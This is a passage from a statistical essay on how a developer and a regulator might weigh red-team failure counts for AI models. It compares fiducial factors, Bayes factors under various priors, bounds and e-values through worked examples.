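The team compared the GFF with four other measures: a likelihood ratio that plugs in the best-fitting values under each hypothesis, and three Bayes factors with different priors. The prosecution's prior was very vague about the broken window, to make the questioned fragments seem compatible with it, while the defence's was very narrow, to make them seem different. The team described the third, an "oracle" prior, as centred on the values that generated their artificial data.

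The team ran three simulations. In the first, they generated artificial data with 150 known measurements per window. All five methods tended to favour the true hypothesis, and it hardly mattered which prior they used. The GFF was the best calibrated.

The second simulation also used artificial data but had only three known measurements, as in the real cases. When the defence was right, the Bayes factor supported it about ten times more strongly with the defence's prior than with the prosecution's. When the prosecution was right, the two priors tended to produce Bayes factors that favoured opposite hypotheses. The Bayes factor with the defence's prior was so badly calibrated that the software for checking calibration crashed. The plug-in likelihood ratio tended to favour the prosecution whoever was right, because three measurements are too few for stable estimates. The GFF tended to favour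 the true hypothesis and was reasonably well calibrated for such small samples.

The Bayes factors nevertheless discriminated better than the GFF. Even those computed from the defence's prior were clearly higher when the prosecution was right, though they usually stayed below 1 and so still favoured the defence. An analyst with enough test cases could rescale such ratios to improve their calibration without harming discrimination. The study did not compare the GFF with a rescaled Bayes factor.

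The third simulation used the real measurements and gave much the same results, except that the GFF's values were less extreme. In the published article, Williams and colleagues call the GFF "relatively well calibrated" on these data, aside from four runs involving one unusual window.

The preprint, *Generalized fiducial factor* (Williams, Ommen and Hannig, 2020), described the GFF as well calibrated for values below 10⁷ and attributed the problems above that to three very large values in cases where the defence was right. The questioned glass in those cases may have looked unlike anything in the database, which would make the ratio's denominator tiny. The published version drops the 10⁷ figure, corrects the estimated spread between windows and acknowledges that the Bayes factors discriminated better. It also changes the preprint's conclusion that the team had "constructed and validated"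 a GFF to "constructed and evaluated".

The 10⁷ figure was too high for a test of this size. A calibrated method gives a ratio of 10,000 or more in at most one defence-true case in 10,000, so we would expect at most 0.3 such ratios among 3,000 cases. The simulation therefore had almost no power to confirm good calibration between 10,000 and 10⁷. It could detect only very bad calibration, as it did with the three huge values, since a calibrated GFF would give a ratio above 10⁷ in at most one defence-true case in ten million.

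### How fair the comparison was

The team chose the prosecution's and defence's priors to represent extreme beliefs, and argued that an expert could reasonably hold any belief in between. The settings in their appendix show how extreme the priors were. In the database, the log concentration of the first element typically had a standard deviation of about 0.030 between fragments of the same window. The table shows the corresponding standard deviation under each prior, calculated as the square root of the average variance. The last two columns assume a typical window and a vague prior for its average composition.

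| Prior | Before any measurements | After 3 known measurements | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| Oracle | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Defence | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.023 |

All three priors understate how much fragments of the same window vary. The defence's prior understates it the most, and it carries about as much weight as 100 measurements, so three real ones barely change it. Ordinary variation within a window then counts as evidence that the fragments came from different windows, which is why the Bayes factor under this prior favoured the defence even when the prosecution was right. Most of the error is gone after 150 measurements.

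Despite its name, the oracle prior has an average variance only 1/24 of the database's estimate. The team entered that estimate as the scale matrix of an inverse-Wishart distribution, whose average at their settings is the scale matrix divided by 24. The prosecution's prior came closest to the real variation, even though the team had designed it to be extreme.

In court, a prosecutor could attack the defence's prior by pointing to the 659 windows in the database. The study therefore shows how much a determined expert could change the Bayes factor through the choice of prior when there are three measurements, which is worth knowing when the experts work for opposing sides. It doesn't show how much two experts' Bayes factors would differ if both had to justify their priors from the database. The fairest comparison would have been with a Bayes factor whose prior matched the variation in the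 database.

The GFF was also based on a different model of the windows, with a t distribution for window averages instead of the normal distribution used for the Bayes factors. The t distribution makes unusual windows more likely, so some of the difference in calibration may come from the choice of distribution rather than from fiducial inference. The preprint, but not the published article, says that the GFF's less extreme values on real data might mean that it is less robust to a wrong model, or that the normal distribution fits the windows better.

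Another difference is that the team approximated the denominator of the ratio. A full calculation would average over the unknown deviation of every window in the database, but the team found this too slow and used a single estimate for each window. The number they tested therefore only approximates the GFF they defined, and it ignores some of the uncertainty about the database. With 659 windows the effect may be small, but the study does not measure it.

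The top of the ratio raises a more basic question, because it turns out to be Bayesian. For the broken window, the factor J, which stands in for the prior, splits into one part that depends only on the data and another that depends only on A, so the fiducial distribution is also the posterior under a fixed prior. If Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances between fragments, that prior is flat in the window's average and proportional to

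|Σ|^(−(p + 1)/2),

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. This is a standard default prior that goes back to Jeffreys. It is so vague that after three measurements of two elements, the average variance is still infinite. Two questioned fragments that lie some way from the known ones are then not very improbable, which helps to explain why the GFF rarely makes the kind of error that the defence's prior caused.

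Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one can read the GFF as a Bayes factor with particular "objective, data-driven priors". They also describe how to calculate a Bayes factor by first updating default priors on other data, but they did not include one in their simulations. Its numerator could have been identical to the GFF's, so comparing the two would have shown how much of the GFF's advantage came from the fiducial method and how much from using a vague prior.

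## Whether a fiducial comparison of red-team results is prior-free

Failure counts could take the place of glass measurements in the generalized fiducial factor. The developer's trials would stand in for the fragments known to come from the broken window, and the regulator's trials for the fragments found on the suspect. Trials on other models would replace the database of windows. The ratio would then be

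GFF = (average probability of the regulator's count at the developer's failure rate) / (average probability of that count for another model).

The numerator averages over the fiducial distribution that the developer's trials give for the failure rate, and the denominator averages over the failure rates of other models.

A regulator can use this ratio to assess whether both parties' trials show the same failure rate. This is useful if the developer may have changed the model after testing it, or if the two laboratories may have scored failures differently. But the ratio does not assess whether the new model is safer than the old one.

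### Zero failures in one test and two in the other

Suppose the developer saw no failures in 20 trials, and the regulator then saw two in 20. At a failure rate p, the probability of the regulator's count is 190 · p² · (1 − p)^18. The top of the GFF is the average of this probability over the fiducial distribution from the developer's clean trials. Those trials only place p between 0 and a random upper end, so the average depends on how the analyst reduces the interval to a single distribution. The upper end follows Beta(1, 20), which gives

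190 · 20 · 2 / (38 · 39 · 40) = 0.128.

The table shows the same calculation for the other reductions, and for a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

| Distribution for the developer's failure rate | Probability of 2 failures in 20 |
|---|---|
| Lower end | 0 |
| Average of the two ends | 0.064 |
| Geometric mean (Jeffreys posterior) | 0.066 |
| Posterior under the uniform prior | 0.125 |
| Upper end | 0.128 |

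At the lower end the failure rate is exactly zero, so the regulator could not have seen any failures. The average of the two ends is therefore half of the upper end's 0.128, or 0.064.

The GFF's denominator can matter even more. Suppose the regulator has tested so many other models that it knows how their failure rates are distributed. If the rates follow Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 10%, another model would fail twice in 20 trials with probability 0.156. With the geometric mean in the numerator, the GFF is 0.43, which favours different rates by a factor of 2.3. If the rates follow Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%, the probability is 0.023 and the GFF is 2.9, which favours the same rate. Two failures are surprising after the developer's clean run, but they would be even more surprising from another model in this safer population.

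The glass study's database covered 659 windows. A regulator might have comparable trials on only a dozen models, so it would have to assume a shape for the distribution of their failure rates.

### Why the other comparisons have no GFF

The developer wants to compare "the new model's rate is lower" with "it is higher". A Bayesian gets the Bayes factor for this by dividing the odds after the trials by the odds before them. The fiducial argument also gives odds after the trials (in the 3-and-0 example, at least 7.7 to 1 that the new model is safer), but it gives no odds before them to divide by. An analyst could use even odds, since nothing distinguishes the models beforehand, but that would be assuming prior odds.

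Comparing "equal rates" with "different rates" has a similar problem. The GFF needs data other than the evidence to form its fiducial distributions, and if all 40 trials are the evidence, there are no other data. Before any trials, the fiducial interval for each failure rate runs from 0 to 1.

The analyst can set some trials aside to form the fiducial distributions and use the rest as evidence. In the 0-and-0 example, with the geometric mean, setting aside 5 trials per model gives a factor of 1.9 in favour of equal rates, 10 gives 1.4, and 15 gives 1.2. The analyst has to choose how many to set aside, and the evidence gets weaker as that number grows because fewer trials remain to be evaluated.

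In the 3-and-0 example, the answer also depends on when the failures happened. Suppose the analyst sets aside the first 10 trials on each model. If the old model's three failures were all in those 10 trials, the remaining trials favour equal rates by a factor of 1.6. If the failures all came later, the remaining trials favour different rates by a factor of 6.4. The order of independent trials carries no information about the failure rate, so it should not change the conclusion. The Bayes factor under the Jeffreys prior uses all 40 trials and favours different rates by a factor of 1.6 in both cases.

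### Nobody states a prior

Williams and colleagues describe generalized fiducial inference as "prior-free". In one sense it clearly is, because neither party has to say how probable it thought each failure rate was.

Liu, Hannig and Murph (2022), in *A Geometric Perspective on Bayesian and Generalized Fiducial Inference*, compare two simulations to show where the fiducial method dispenses with the prior. In the Bayesian simulation, a computer draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data at that value, and keeps the value if the simulated data match the real data. For a failure rate with a uniform prior and 20 trials without a failure, it keeps about one draw in 21. In the fiducial simulation, the computer draws only the random numbers used to generate data, then solves for the failure rates that would have turned them into 20 trials without a failure. Such a rate always exists,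 so the computer keeps every draw and never has to draw a rate from a prior.

The factor J, which replaces the prior in the formula for continuous data, is not a free choice either. Martin (2023) criticises fiducial inference in *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* but accepts that the model and a measure of distance determine J completely.

Liu and Martin (2014), in *Frameworks for prior-free posterior probabilistic inference*, nevertheless deny that the method is prior-free. In Fisher's instrument example, the error is fixed but unknown once the reading is known. They argue that still treating it as random must therefore use information that is in neither the reading nor the model. They add that no probability distribution can express complete ignorance, because every distribution specifies the relative plausibility of any two values.

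This argument shows that the fiducial step is an extra assumption, but not that it favours one party, since the developer and the regulator would both make it in the same way. Sharing the assumption is an advantage for two parties who distrust each other's priors.

### Other choices with the same effect

Avoiding a stated prior helps less if another choice can change the answer just as much. In the worked case, choosing between the average, the geometric mean and the upper end changes the top of the GFF by a factor of two. The priors used earlier give a tenfold range, with 0.125 for the uniform prior, 0.017 for Beta(1, 99) and 0.013 for Beta(0.1, 0.9). The usual reductions therefore change the answer less than the priors do, unless someone uses the lower end.

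But the GFF also requires choosing whose trials to treat as the known source and whose as the questioned source. For glass the roles are obvious, but here nothing determines them. The table shows the GFF for both assignments, with their geometric mean. The last column gives a Bayes factor that treats the tested model as one more member of the population of models, so the population serves as the prior.

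| Failure rates of other models | GFF, developer's trials as known source | GFF, regulator's trials as known source | Bayes factor with the population as prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 2.9 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

In the safer population, swapping the roles changes a factor of 2.9 in favor of the same rate into a factor of about 5 in favor of different rates. After two failures in 20, the geometric mean gives the regulator's test an average failure rate of 12%. A model with that rate would rarely produce the developer's clean run, though most models in the population would produce it easily. The Bayes factor is the same in either order because it always uses the population's distribution of failure rates, whichever party tests the model.

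The analyst also chooses how to write the equation that generates the data. Murph and colleagues describe an example with several correlated measurements, in which one way of writing the equation makes the fiducial distribution depend on the arbitrary order in which the analyst lists the measurements. Liu, Hannig and Murph note that replacing the usual measure of distance can also change the fiducial density when there are more observations than parameters. Taraldsen and Lindqvist find that even for models with a unique answer, the analyst may have to specify a fiducial model and an added condition, because the sampling distribution alone does not determine the result.

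A developer would probably find these choices harder to exploit than a prior, because their effect on the answer is harder to predict. But the choices can still determine which hypothesis the data favour, as swapping the roles did.

### An unstated prior

With the geometric mean, the fiducial answer is a Bayesian one with an unstated prior, since a Bayesian using the Jeffreys prior would calculate exactly the 0.066 found in the worked case.

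The two ends also correspond to fixed priors, but the average does not. Dividing the densities of the two ends by the likelihood leaves 1/(1 − p) for the upper end, which favours very high failure rates, and 1/p for the lower end, which favours very low ones. Both priors integrate to infinity.

Williams and colleagues accept that one can read the GFF as a Bayes factor, but they do not think this undermines the method. They justify it by the fiducial argument and treat the Bayesian reading as optional. They also argue that a prior built for any purpose other than expressing real prior knowledge is not properly Bayesian.

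Lindley worked out in 1958 when the two approaches agree. He considered a single parameter and a single continuous measurement whose fiducial distribution comes directly from its cumulative distribution function. *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling* (2020) restates the result: the fiducial distribution is a Bayesian posterior if and only if we can transform the measurement and the parameter so that

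transformed measurement = transformed parameter + random error,

where the distribution of the error does not depend on the parameter. Statisticians call this a location model. The matching prior is flat in the transformed parameter.

For example, if an expert needs time θU to jailbreak a model, the logarithm of that time is log θ + log U, which is a location model. The matching prior is flat in log θ, and therefore proportional to 1/θ in θ, which is why the 1/θ prior gave the fiducial answer earlier. *Fiducial, confidence and objective Bayesian posterior distributions for a multidimensional parameter* (2016) gives the general rule that for a location or scale parameter, the fiducial distribution equals the posterior under the Jeffreys prior.

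A count of failures is not continuous, so Lindley's theorem does not apply to it exactly. With many trials and a rate not too close to 0 or 1, the transformation arcsin(√p) gives approximately a location model, because the observed value scatters around the true one with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), whatever the rate. A flat prior for arcsin(√p) is the Jeffreys prior for p, which helps to explain why that prior appears in fiducial calculations for counts. With 20 trials and rare failures, the approximation is poor and the reductions disagree most.

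Lindley's theorem poses a problem for calling the method prior-free. If a location model exists, the answer is the same as the posterior from a particular prior. Otherwise, the answer is not a posterior, and it generally fails Lindley's other test, on updating in batches. *The fiducial-Bayes fusion* (2023) points out that this failure affects a broad class of cases.

Liu and Martin take the agreement in location models as evidence that fiducial inference contains a prior. But two methods can give the same number without using the same assumptions. An ordinary confidence interval for a normal mean has the same limits as the Bayesian interval under a flat prior, and few people would say that it contains a prior. D. A. S. Fraser argues the reverse in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?* (2011). He holds that the posterior in a location model is ordinary confidence, and that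 it can be seriously misleading when the parameter departs from that linear form. So the theorem doesn't settle whether the fiducial result depends on a prior or the Bayesian result is a form of confidence. This makes no practical difference to the regulator, because in both cases anyone who objects to the Jeffreys prior in a particular case has the same reason to object to the 0.066.

### The strength of the evidence with few trials

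Someone who doesn't care about the philosophy might still want the GFF if its numbers were reliable. The general theorems about fiducial distributions show that, as the sample grows, the distribution approaches a normal one centred on the best-fitting value, as a Bayesian posterior does. They don't guarantee anything about 20 trials.

In the worked case, the GFF can be off by a factor of nearly four. If other models' failure rates follow Beta(1, 99) and the tested model comes from the same population, the two results together are 0.75 times as probable under equal rates as under different rates. The GFF is 2.9 in one order, which is too high, and 0.20 in the other, which is too low.

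The GFF limits how often the comparison strongly favors the same rate when the regulator's trials come from another model. For any result the developer might have, the numerator assigns probabilities to the regulator's 21 possible counts, and these add up to 1. If the regulator's trials come from another model and the denominator uses the correct population, the average GFF is therefore exactly 1, so a factor of 10 or more in favor of the same rate can occur in at most one such case in ten. Any ordinary probability distribution in the numerator would have this property, including a Bayesian posterior under either party's prior.

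There is no such protection against overstating the evidence for a difference. Suppose both parties test the same model, with a failure rate of 5%. In 23% of such comparisons, the developer sees no failures and the regulator sees at least one. Using the lower end then gives a GFF of zero, which means infinitely strong evidence for a difference that does not exist.

### False confidence

A more general objection, which applies to both fiducial distributions and Bayesian posteriors, comes from work on satellites. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) studied how operators estimate the risk that two objects in orbit will collide. Operators track both objects, derive a probability distribution for the distance between them at closest approach, and calculate the probability of a collision.

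When the tracking data are poor, this distribution spreads over a large area and very little of it falls on the small region where the satellites collide, so worse data make the satellites look safer. If the uncertainty is ten times the combined size of the satellites, the calculated probability of a miss is always at least 99.5%, even if they are heading straight for each other.

Acting on smaller probabilities of collision doesn't reliably solve this. A group at NASA treats any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold flags 91% of head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' size, 65% when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than about 34 times.

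They then prove that something similar happens with almost any method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution for an unknown quantity. The false confidence theorem says that for any true value and any level of confidence below 100%, there is a false claim to which the method will almost always give at least that much confidence. To prove this, they draw an interval around the true value so narrow that the distribution hardly ever puts much probability inside it. The false claim that the true value lies outside the interval then almost always gets nearly all of the probability. The argument works for any sample size.

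Many statisticians have not been troubled by this, as Martin admits. If a model's failure rate is exactly 5%, the false claim that it isn't between 4.999% and 5.001% will look nearly certain, but nobody would base a decision on that claim. The theorem matters only if it also affects claims that people make. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) stresses that analysts generally do not know which claims the theorem affects.

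*Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) identifies one large group of claims at risk of false confidence when data are normally distributed, namely claims that the truth lies outside a convex set. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In one example, the pair of unknown means lies at a distance of exactly 1 from the origin, and the false claim that the distance is greater than 1 always gets a probability above 0.6.

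The claim that two failure rates differ by more than some margin has this form, because the pairs of rates within the margin form a convex band. A regulator might care about such a claim. Suppose that two models both fail 10% of the time and that each gets 20 trials. The claim that their rates differ by more than one percentage point is then false, but with the geometric mean its fiducial probability is above 85% unless neither model fails in any trial, which happens only 1.5% of the time. So a regulator who relied on this probability would almost always think that the models probably differ by more than the margin. The Jeffreys prior gives the same probabilities, so a Bayesian who used it by default would be misled too.

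This happens for the same reason as with the satellites. After 20 trials, the distribution for each failure rate is much wider than one percentage point. If the failure rates were 10%, each model would need about 1,800 trials to bring the standard error of the difference down to one point.

The developer's claim that the new model's rate is lower seems safer. Martin proves that in a class of models with suitable symmetry, including location models, claims about linear functions of the parameters do not suffer from false confidence. "The new rate minus the old rate is below zero" is such a claim, although failure counts fit those models only approximately. The theorem also does not literally apply to the GFF, which compares probabilities of data and does not give a probability to a claim. But it does apply when someone uses the underlying fiducial distributions to say how probable a claim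 is.

### Martin's alternative to a single probability

Martin concludes that without prior information, data cannot support a full probability distribution for an unknown quantity. He proposes instead to give every claim two numbers, one for how strongly the data support it and one for how plausible it remains given the data. In ordinary probability these are equal, because any belief not assigned to "the satellites will collide" goes to "they will miss". In Martin's system, both claims can have low support.

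The calculation starts with a measure of how well a rate p fits a result, which is the likelihood at p divided by the highest likelihood at any rate. The possibility of p is the probability, if p were true, of a result that fits p no better than the observed one does. A claim is as possible as the most possible rate it allows, and

support for a claim = 1 − possibility of its opposite.

We can apply this to the new model's 20 clean trials and the claim that its failure rate is below 10%. If the rate is exactly 10%, the results that fit no better than a clean run are the clean run itself and six or more failures, which have a total probability of 0.133. Higher rates are less possible, so the possibility that the rate is 10% or more is 0.133, and the support for a lower rate is 0.867. The possibility of a lower rate is 1, because the best-fitting rate is zero.

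The geometric mean gives the same claim a probability of 96%. If the true rate were just above 10%, the claim would be false, but about 12% of tests would still be clean, and the analyst would report 96% in each of them. Martin's method would give support of 87% in those tests. Under his method, a false claim gets support of 87% or more in at most 13% of tests, and the corresponding limit holds at every other level of support, for every claim and any number of trials.

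It also handles the margin example better. When two models fail equally often in their trials, equal rates fit the data best, so the claim that the rates differ by more than one percentage point has zero support. The geometric mean gives that claim a probability of about 91% when each model fails two of 20 trials.

Martin sees some value in the fiducial distribution. In models with the right symmetry, it is the ordinary probability distribution closest to the two-number answer, and both give the same confidence limits. This explains why fiducial intervals often work well. The two can disagree when the analyst uses the distribution for something else, such as inference about a nonlinear function of the parameter. In Martin's example of nine spins of a roulette wheel, the two methods agree about the average angle but not about its cosine.

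### What defenders of fiducial inference can reply

Fiducial statisticians have a good answer to part of this. In *Demystifying Inferential Models*, Cui and Hannig (2022) prove that the fiducial probability of a claim always lies between its support and its possibility for methods like Martin's that use the same equation as the fiducial distribution. This holds at least when every draw of the random numbers fits some parameter value, as it does for failure counts. Cui and Hannig think the gap between support and possibility may be too wide. In the usual versions, a claim with any support has a possibility of 1, so at most one of the two numbers is informative (in the example above, the 0.867).

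They also show that these methods require the analyst to choose a rule for predicting the unobserved random numbers. The guarantee holds only if the analyst chooses the rule before the data arrive. Someone who chose it afterwards could raise the support for a favourite claim to match a fiducial probability. An analyst could therefore manipulate the two-number approach too, though a regulator could prevent this by requiring the rule in advance.

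The defence of the GFF closest to its original purpose is that its choices are conventions. If everyone who compares red-team results uses the same equation and the same reduction, neither the developer nor the regulator can tailor them to the case. This is a strong practical argument, but it supports any fixed convention. A rule requiring the Jeffreys prior would be just as hard to tailor, and in the worked case it would give the same 0.066. It would also give a Bayes factor for equal against different rates without setting any trials aside.

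Defenders can also point out that calibration is testable. Murph and colleagues describe the coverage of fiducial intervals as "close but not exact" and rely on simulations to show that it is close enough. Red teams could also run such tests on real models. They could split the trials on one model into two sets to create cases where the rate is the same, and pair sets from different models to create cases where it probably isn't. But ten models provide only 45 pairs, which overlap, compared with more than 100,000 possible mismatched pairs in the glass data. Simulations can provide as many cases as needed, but someone has to choose how often to use each failure rate. That choice is effectively a prior distribution, although the parties can at least debate it openly and try several.

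The last reply is to report the whole interval instead of reducing it to a single point. In the worked case, an analyst who always picks the point in the interval that makes two failures least probable gets 0 for the numerator of the GFF. One who always picks the point that makes them most probable gets 0.134, slightly more than the upper end of the interval gives. If other models' rates follow Beta(1, 99), the GFF can therefore range from 0 to 5.9. This range is less misleading than the single value of 2.9, because it shows that the results are compatible with both strong evidence for different rates and moderate evidence for the same rate. It still depends on the assumed population and on whose trials come first, so the regulator would have to report those too.

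## Other measures that limit the influence of the prior

The developer and the regulator can report a range for Bayes factors too, by calculating one for every prior that either of them would accept and publishing the lowest and the highest. Statisticians have also developed default Bayes factors that use part of the data to form the prior, e-values that limit false alarms whatever the failure rate is, and a conservative method that searches for the least favourable prior. All of these still require choices, though a bad choice does less damage in some of them than in others. The relative belief ratio, which Al-Labadi and colleagues prefer to the Bayes factor, still needs a prior, because it divides the posterior probability of a hypothesis by its prior probability.

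### Ranges and bounds

Suppose the two parties accept every Beta(1, b) prior with b between 1 and 99. In the 3-and-0 example, the Bayes factor for different rates then ranges from 0.81 to 2.8, so the trials are at best weak evidence of a difference, and under some of these priors they slightly favour equal rates. In the 0-and-0 example, the Bayes factor for equal rates ranges from 1.03 to 10.8, or from practically no evidence to strong evidence. If the parties only want to compare "new rate lower" with "new rate higher", the Bayes factor in the 3-and-0 example stays between 15 and 18, so the choice among these priors makes little difference.

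These ranges depend on which priors the parties allow. If they allow any prior at all for the two separate rates, the Bayes factor for different rates can be as close to zero as one likes, because a prior could concentrate on failure rates near 100%, where the observed counts are almost impossible. But there is an upper limit. An average can't exceed the highest value that goes into it, so no prior can make the data more probable than the best-fitting pair of rates does. In the 3-and-0 example, that pair is 15% and 0%, and the best-fitting common rate is 7.5%. Compared with that common rate, no prior for the separate rates can give a Bayes factor above

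(0.15^3 · 0.85^17) / (0.075^3 · 0.925^37) = 9.0.

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) discuss this number in *E-values as statistical evidence* under its usual name, the generalized likelihood ratio. Reporting it as a Bayes factor exaggerates the evidence, because it uses rates chosen to fit the data. But it is very useful as a limit on what others can claim. If the regulator sets the common rate at 7.5%, the developer cannot choose a prior that makes this result strong evidence of a difference. Someone who started with even odds would still have to give equal failure rates a probability of at least 10%. A fourth failure by the old model would raise the limit to 20.

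The limit halves to 4.5 if the prior has to treat the models alike. Such a prior must give the pair "old 0%, new 15%" as much weight as the pair "old 15%, new 0%", and the data are impossible under the first pair. The Beta(0.1, 0.9) prior also treats the models alike, and it exceeded this limit earlier, at 6.5, only because the same prior spread the common rate over values that fit badly. The priors under both hypotheses therefore matter, and a limit on one helps only if the other is fixed. For the 0-and-0 result, the best-fitting rates are zero under both hypotheses and the limit is 1, so no prior can make two runs without failures favour a difference over a common rate of zero.

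López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing*, use a similar range in political science, where researchers weigh documents and interviews for and against an explanation of an event. They count the observations on each side and treat them as a sample from a larger pool. The researcher's hypothesis is that more than half of the pool supports the explanation, and the rival is that at most half does. They calculate the probability of the counts under the researcher's hypothesis by averaging over all shares above one half, with equal weights.

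They calculate the probability of the counts under the rival in two ways. The first takes the same kind of average over all shares below one half. The second uses a share of exactly one half, which is the rival's best case when most observations go against it. With 9 of 12 observations supporting the researcher's hypothesis, the two Bayes factors are 20.67 and 2.73. The team sets the rival aside only if the first factor is at least 20 and the second is above 1.

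We can apply this to red teaming if the tester tries each attack once on both models, so that the trials form 20 pairs. In the 3-and-0 example, only the old model failed in three pairs, and neither failed in the other 17. Let θ be the probability that, when exactly one model fails, it is the old one. θ is above one half exactly when the old model has the higher failure rate. The probability that all three failures belong to the old model is θ^3, which averages 15/32 over values of θ above one half and 1/32 over values below, and is 1/8 at one half. The Bayes factor for the new model being safer is 15 against its being less safe and 3.75 against the two being equally safe. The first is below 20, so under the rule the regulator would not accept the developer's claim. With four failures against none, the Bayes factors would be 31 and 6.2, and the regulator would accept the claim. In the 0-and-0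 example, both Bayes factors are 1.

The range is narrower than it looks, because the worst case is taken only for the rival hypothesis, while the average for the researcher's hypothesis always uses equal weights. With other weights for both hypotheses, López and colleagues get 7.35 or 28.08 instead of 20.67, and 7.35 reverses their decision. They point out that also taking the worst case for the researcher's hypothesis would bring the Bayes factor close to zero whenever even one observation favoured the rival.

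They also calculate how biased the search for evidence would have to be to change the conclusion. A red team's search can also be biased, for example if the team developed its attacks against the old model. If the attacks double the odds that the old model is the one that fails, the Bayes factors for the 3-and-0 result fall from 15 and 3.75 to 6.8 and 2.1.

### Forming the prior from part of the data

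A default Bayes factor updates a vague prior on a small training sample, then uses the other trials to compare the hypotheses. With this approach, the generalized fiducial factor depended on which trials the analyst set aside for training. The intrinsic Bayes factor, which James Berger and Luis Pericchi proposed in 1996, addresses this problem by averaging over all possible training samples.

For the 3-and-0 result, a training sample of one trial on each model can be chosen in 20 · 20 = 400 ways. We start with uniform priors. In 340 of the samples both models passed, and the remaining trials then favour different rates by a factor of 1.07. In the other 60 the old model failed, and the remaining trials favour equal rates by a factor of 1.9. The average Bayes factor for different rates is 0.99, so the evidence is almost perfectly neutral. The order of the trials no longer matters, because the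 average includes every possible training sample.

Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor, from 1995, avoids choosing particular trials. It raises the likelihood of all the data to a small power, such as 1/20, and uses the result to update the prior. The likelihood raised to the remaining power, 19/20, then serves as evidence. The table shows the results for both examples.

| Starting prior | Fraction used for training | 3-and-0: factor for different rates | 0-and-0: factor for equal rates |
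|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 0.81 | 10.8 |
| Uniform | 1/20 | 0.99 | 8.1 |
| Uniform | 1/2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Jeffreys | None | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| Jeffreys | 1/20 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Training brings the answers from the two starting priors closer together. For the 0-and-0 result, they differ by a factor of 1.9 without training and 1.3 when half the data are used for training. But training also weakens the evidence, and the fraction of data used for it is a new choice that can matter as much as the prior did. With a uniform starting prior, a larger fraction reduces the evidence for equality from 8.1 to 1.9.

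No fraction works well when trials are few and failures are rare. A training sample of one trial per model is usually enough when measurements are informative, but here it will almost always consist of two passes, which are evidence only against very high failure rates. It would take a training sample of hundreds of trials to learn that the rates are around 1%, and the tester has only 20.

Consonni and La Rocca use imaginary training data instead, which leaves all the real data for the comparison. Their method applies to paired trials and starts with a prior for θ, the probability that the old model is the one that fails when only one does. They imagine a few trials in which only one model fails, generated as if the failure rates were equal. They update the prior on each possible imaginary result, then average the updated priors, weighting each by the probability of its result under equal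 failure rates. This average is the prior for the real analysis. The more imaginary trials there are, the more closely it concentrates around one half.

For three real disagreements that all went against the old model, the Bayes factor in favor of different failure rates is 2^3 times the average of θ^3 under the prior. A uniform prior gives 8 · 1/4 = 2.0. Adding one imaginary disagreement doesn't change this, because the two updated priors, Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2), average to the uniform prior. With two imaginary disagreements the Bayes factor is 1.9, and with ten it is 1.4, so the evidence is weak in every case. Consonni and La Rocca recommend reporting how the Bayes factor changes with the number of imaginary disagreements.

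Concentrating the prior around equality usually prevents an unfair penalty on the "different" hypothesis. In this example it has the opposite effect, because three failures out of three fit extreme values of θ best.

This approach has the advantage of removing the overall failure rate from the calculation. If neither model fails in any pair, there are no disagreements and the Bayes factor is exactly 1, compared with 10.8 in favour of equality under independent uniform priors. However, Consonni and La Rocca say that ignoring the pairs in which both models did the same thing is controversial, and some statisticians think the total number of pairs should count. Three disagreements in 20 pairs and three in 20,000 would mean different things to a regulator in practice, even if they were equally good evidence about which model is safer.

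### E-values for two failure rates

An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Like a calibrated ratio in forensic science, it then has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, so a tester can limit false rejections to 5% by rejecting the null hypothesis only at 20 or above. Chugg and colleagues describe the e-value as the money a gambler has after staking one dollar against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if it were true. A large amount is therefore evidence that the null hypothesis is false.

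A likelihood ratio against one exact rate is always an e-value. For instance, the ratio that *AgentAssay* uses to compare failure rates of 20% and 10% averages exactly 1 if the true rate is 10%. Comparing two models is harder because the hypothesis that their rates are equal does not specify the common rate, and an e-value must average at most 1 whatever that rate is.

Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, found a simple solution. Suppose each pair consists of one trial on each model. The tester chooses a failure rate pa for the old model and pb for the new one, and takes their mean, p0, as the common rate. For each pair, the e-value is

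(probability of the old model's result at pa / its probability at p0) × (probability of the new model's result at pb / its probability at p0).

The tester multiplies these numbers over all pairs. To see why this works, suppose both models really fail at some common rate q, which nobody knows. The first factor then has the average

A = q · pa/p0 + (1 − q) · (1 − pa)/(1 − p0).

The second factor has an average B, given by the same formula with pb in place of pa. Because p0 is halfway between pa and pb, A + B = 2 for every q. Two non-negative numbers that add up to 2 have a product of at most 1. The two trials are independent, so the average for the pair is A · B, which is at most 1 for every q.

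The same argument works pair by pair, so the common rate may change from one attack to the next. If pb is lower than pa, B also gets smaller as the new model's true failure rate rises, so its average stays at or below 1 when the new model is worse than the old one. A large e-value is then evidence against the hypothesis that the new model is no safer, which the developer has to disprove.

For the 3-and-0 result, an e-value built for rates of 15% and 1% uses a common rate of 8%. Each failure of the old model contributes 0.15/0.08, each pass of the old model 0.85/0.92, and each pass of the new model 0.99/0.92. This gives

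1.875^3 · 0.924^17 · 1.076^20 = 7.4.

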